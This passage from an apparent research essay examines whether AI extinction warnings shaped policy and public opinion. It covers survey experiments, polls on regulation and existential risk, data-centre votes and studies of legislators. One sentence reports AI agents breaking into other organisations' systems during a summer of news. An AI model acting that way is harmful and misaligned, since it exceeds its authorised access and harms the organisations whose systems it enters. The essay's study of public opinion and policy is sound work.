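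The rule of November 2026 also has several possible causes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as coming amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions that Congress would scrutinize the administration's record. Officials who wanted to avoid a hearing would have had reason to act regardless of what anyone had said about superintelligence. An agency may also choose a measure first and then look for the most persuasive language to justify it.

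Anthropic's case shows how hard it can be to establish whether public criticism led to a government action. Two courts disagreed about why the company was designated. Lin concluded that officials were punishing it for speaking out, while the appeals court found "no causal connection" and attributed the designation to the failure of the contract talks. A scholar who has only speeches and dates has less evidence than either court had.

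Better evidence would come from drafts, minutes or testimony showing that officials changed their plans because of a warning. Comparing governments helps a little. After hearing the same warning about extinction in 2023, Britain set up an institute without legal powers, while the European Union passed a law with fines. The European Commission had proposed that law in April 2021, before most of the warnings, but the duties on general-purpose models were added later, during negotiations that continued after ChatGPT appeared. The successive drafts of those duties are therefore the place to start tracing the warnings' influence on European law.

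## How the public responds to threat messages

A securitising move succeeds only if an audience accepts it, and a government's own documents can't show whether anyone did. Survey experiments come closer to showing this. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different message, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages probably caused the difference.

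### Headlines about extinction

Critics say that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent across topics, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

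The extinction headlines made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in the third experiment. The effect on that scale was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. The main exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this fell just short of the usual standard for significance. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and by that standard three or four would appear to be confirmed by chance even if headlines had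 no effect. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but it doesn't settle whether extinction warnings distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the warnings could still draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms even if individual opinions don't change. Bareis and colleagues also feared that regulators would be distracted.

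The headlines' limited effect on participants' views matters more for securitisation. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They also thought the two would have about equal impact if they happened, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps many found extinction too abstract to take literally.

The experiments had participants read five headlines once, which is a poor substitute for hearing official speeches over years. Repetition by trusted leaders might persuade people far more, but a small change measured minutes after reading might also disappear within a week. Many participants had probably heard the extinction warning by 2024, so for them the experiments could measure only the added effect of seeing it again.

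People can also believe a warning and do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, and jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have trouble seeing themselves in a story about the whole species. Their preprint comes from campaigning and policy organisations and needs independent replication, but the explanation resembles Buzan and Wæver's view that humanity is a weak referent object.

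### Messages about a race with China

The best-known experiment on AI and an enemy state is now mainly of historical interest. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe put it in a survey of 2,000 Americans in 2018, which the polling firm YouGov ran for them, and reported it in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* the following year. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Three groups then read a short news article:

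- The nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The arms-race article said that the competition could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

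Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

Only the arms-race article had a clear effect. According to GovAI, it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, although that figure is hard to interpret because people answered on a scale of agreement. The nationalist article changed little, perhaps because everyone had already read about the race in the introduction. With three articles and two statements, there were six chances to find an effect, so one clear effect needs confirmation.

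The common-humanity article also changed little, although it contained the same warning of war. This doesn't show that appeals to humanity fail, because the two articles quoted different men, and finding an effect for one article but not the other doesn't prove that their effects differed.

On average, participants weakly supported both more military investment and cooperation, though only 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so someone's opinion on military investment barely helped predict their opinion on cooperation. Many respondents did not treat rivalry and cooperation as alternatives, although officials and scholars tend to.

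The experiment needs a direct replication because it predates ChatGPT and Musk has since founded an AI company, but none seems to have appeared. Polls from 2026 find support both for American leadership in AI and for restraint. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported that public opinion broadly matched the White House's account of a race. But Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reported that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter rules, even when the question warned that China might take the lead. Many Americans seem to accept that there is a race but not that it is a reason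 to regulate less.

Fear of AI may also increase support for its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support using it militarily, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may not want a rival to be the only one that has it, or that some people call AI risky when they mean it is important. The survey measured both attitudes at the same time, so it can't show which came first, and it did not test any messages.

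A 2015 American experiment varied what people read about autonomous weapons. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), support was 61 per cent when the text described the weapons as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when it described them as offensive and no better. Both features changed together, so the difference can't be attributed to the protective purpose alone. The same review found that only about 11.5 per cent of the studies it covered dealt specifically with security.

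### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have directly compared threat framing with risk framing of AI. Hoes and Gilardi compared different dangers and benefits. Zhang and Dafoe came closer, because their nationalist article named an adversary and their arms-race article described a situation that could lead to harm. But the articles also differed in the danger they described and the people they quoted.

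The claim that threat framing makes the public more willing to accept emergency powers over AI rests on theory and on evidence from other subjects, because no one has run a proper test. Such a test would change the wording but keep the danger and the speaker the same. Two groups could read a minister's warning that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, worded as a threat for one group and as a risk for the other. Researchers would then ask whether people support something that normal rules forbid, such as seizing the model without a court order. Asking about "more regulation" would not test the claim, because people can want that for almost any product.

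### What the polls measured

Headlines often conflate three opinions: that governments should regulate AI, that AI threatens human survival, and that the danger justifies breaking normal rules. Only the second and third are relevant to securitisation.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, asked about the first two and came close to asking about the third. The table also includes a question from Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, and a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three states. Data for Progress and the advocacy group Guardrails Action released that poll in the autumn, and Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported it.

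| What it measures | What people were asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Support for regulation | Whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Support for regulation | Whether to create a federal agency to monitor AI programs and enforce regulation (Program for Public Consultation) | 80% in favour |
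| Belief in a threat to survival | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Belief in a threat to survival | Whether AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival (Common Dreams) | 65% agree in Iowa, 61% in Michigan, 60% in Ohio |
| Something close to an exceptional measure | Whether American companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% chose this |

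The Hindustan Times reported that 71 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents preferred stricter guardrails, but they were apparently choosing between candidates, not policies. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy said the pollsters had asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a candidate who wanted guardrails and a somewhat slower pace or one who wanted to press ahead. He was paraphrasing, so the exact wording may differ. The result shows which way people lean between two options, and someone could choose the first candidate because of electricity prices or deepfakes.

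A person who puts the chance at one in 1,000 might reasonably be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. The share who were very concerned, 38 per cent, is a better estimate of how many Americans take the danger seriously, though these respondents did not say they expected it to happen.

In the same poll, taken after a summer of news about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, 52 per cent were still more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. This is consistent with the theory that people find threats easier to grasp when somebody intends them. Most respondents (74 per cent) had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who had given some of the most prominent warnings, so they were not simply deferring to the industry.

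Support for a halt was much lower than support for rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Even those who wanted companies to stop may have had an ordinary licensing system in mind, like the one for new medicines. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, asked people to choose between policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards both to no regulation and to a ban. The institute campaigns on AI policy, but it paired each option with the strongest objection to it. These answers look like support for risk framing or normal politics.

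Opinion on international action depends heavily on the question asked. The Program for Public Consultation found large majorities in both parties for a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. In May, Fox News found registered voters split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate with other countries, although nearly eight in ten thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people in seven countries compared packages of rules whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred international rules to national ones, most clearly for military AI. They were not shown a particular warning before choosing, so the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

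### Votes on data centres

People can state an attitude without acting on it, but in November 2026 Americans also voted on data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) counts 41 ballot measures that limited data centres or related construction, of which voters approved 40. Ohio banned new data centres, and Maine stopped their construction for 180 days. The measures alone do not show that voters accepted the claim that AI is an emergency.

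Their reasons seem to have been more local. In the article's August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of water or electricity. Another 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. Voters can therefore restrict AI drastically without believing that it threatens humanity, so a ban is weak evidence that a warning about extinction succeeded.

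### Legislators and officials

The public rarely decides on exceptional measures. Paul Roe distinguishes moral support from formal consent, and by that distinction legislators are the more important audience for many of these measures, but few experiments have studied legislators. In an experiment described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank.

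Schiff and Schiff found that, compared with the last group, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories increased it by 34 per cent. Emails about ethics attracted as much interest as emails about the economy. The experiment shows that a message can get a legislator's attention, which is a much earlier step than agreement. It did not compare either subject with national security, and the offices received the emails a year before ChatGPT was released.

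Researchers have also surveyed officials. *How new issues become polarized* (Schiff) used answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states to study how AI became a partisan issue, but the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and those who replied may be unusually interested in AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes a project that surveys policymakers, military planners and technical experts on questions such as the probability of losing control of AI. These groups are much closer to the audience that could approve secrecy or a seizure, but surveys of their beliefs do not show which warnings, if any, persuaded them.

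Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." She was criticising the habit of invoking China, and hers is one insider's impression. A researcher could test it much as the Schiffs did, by sending every congressional office the same proposal for better security at AI laboratories and mentioning China in half of the emails. Replies would still measure only interest, but the researcher could later check which offices sponsored a bill on the proposal.
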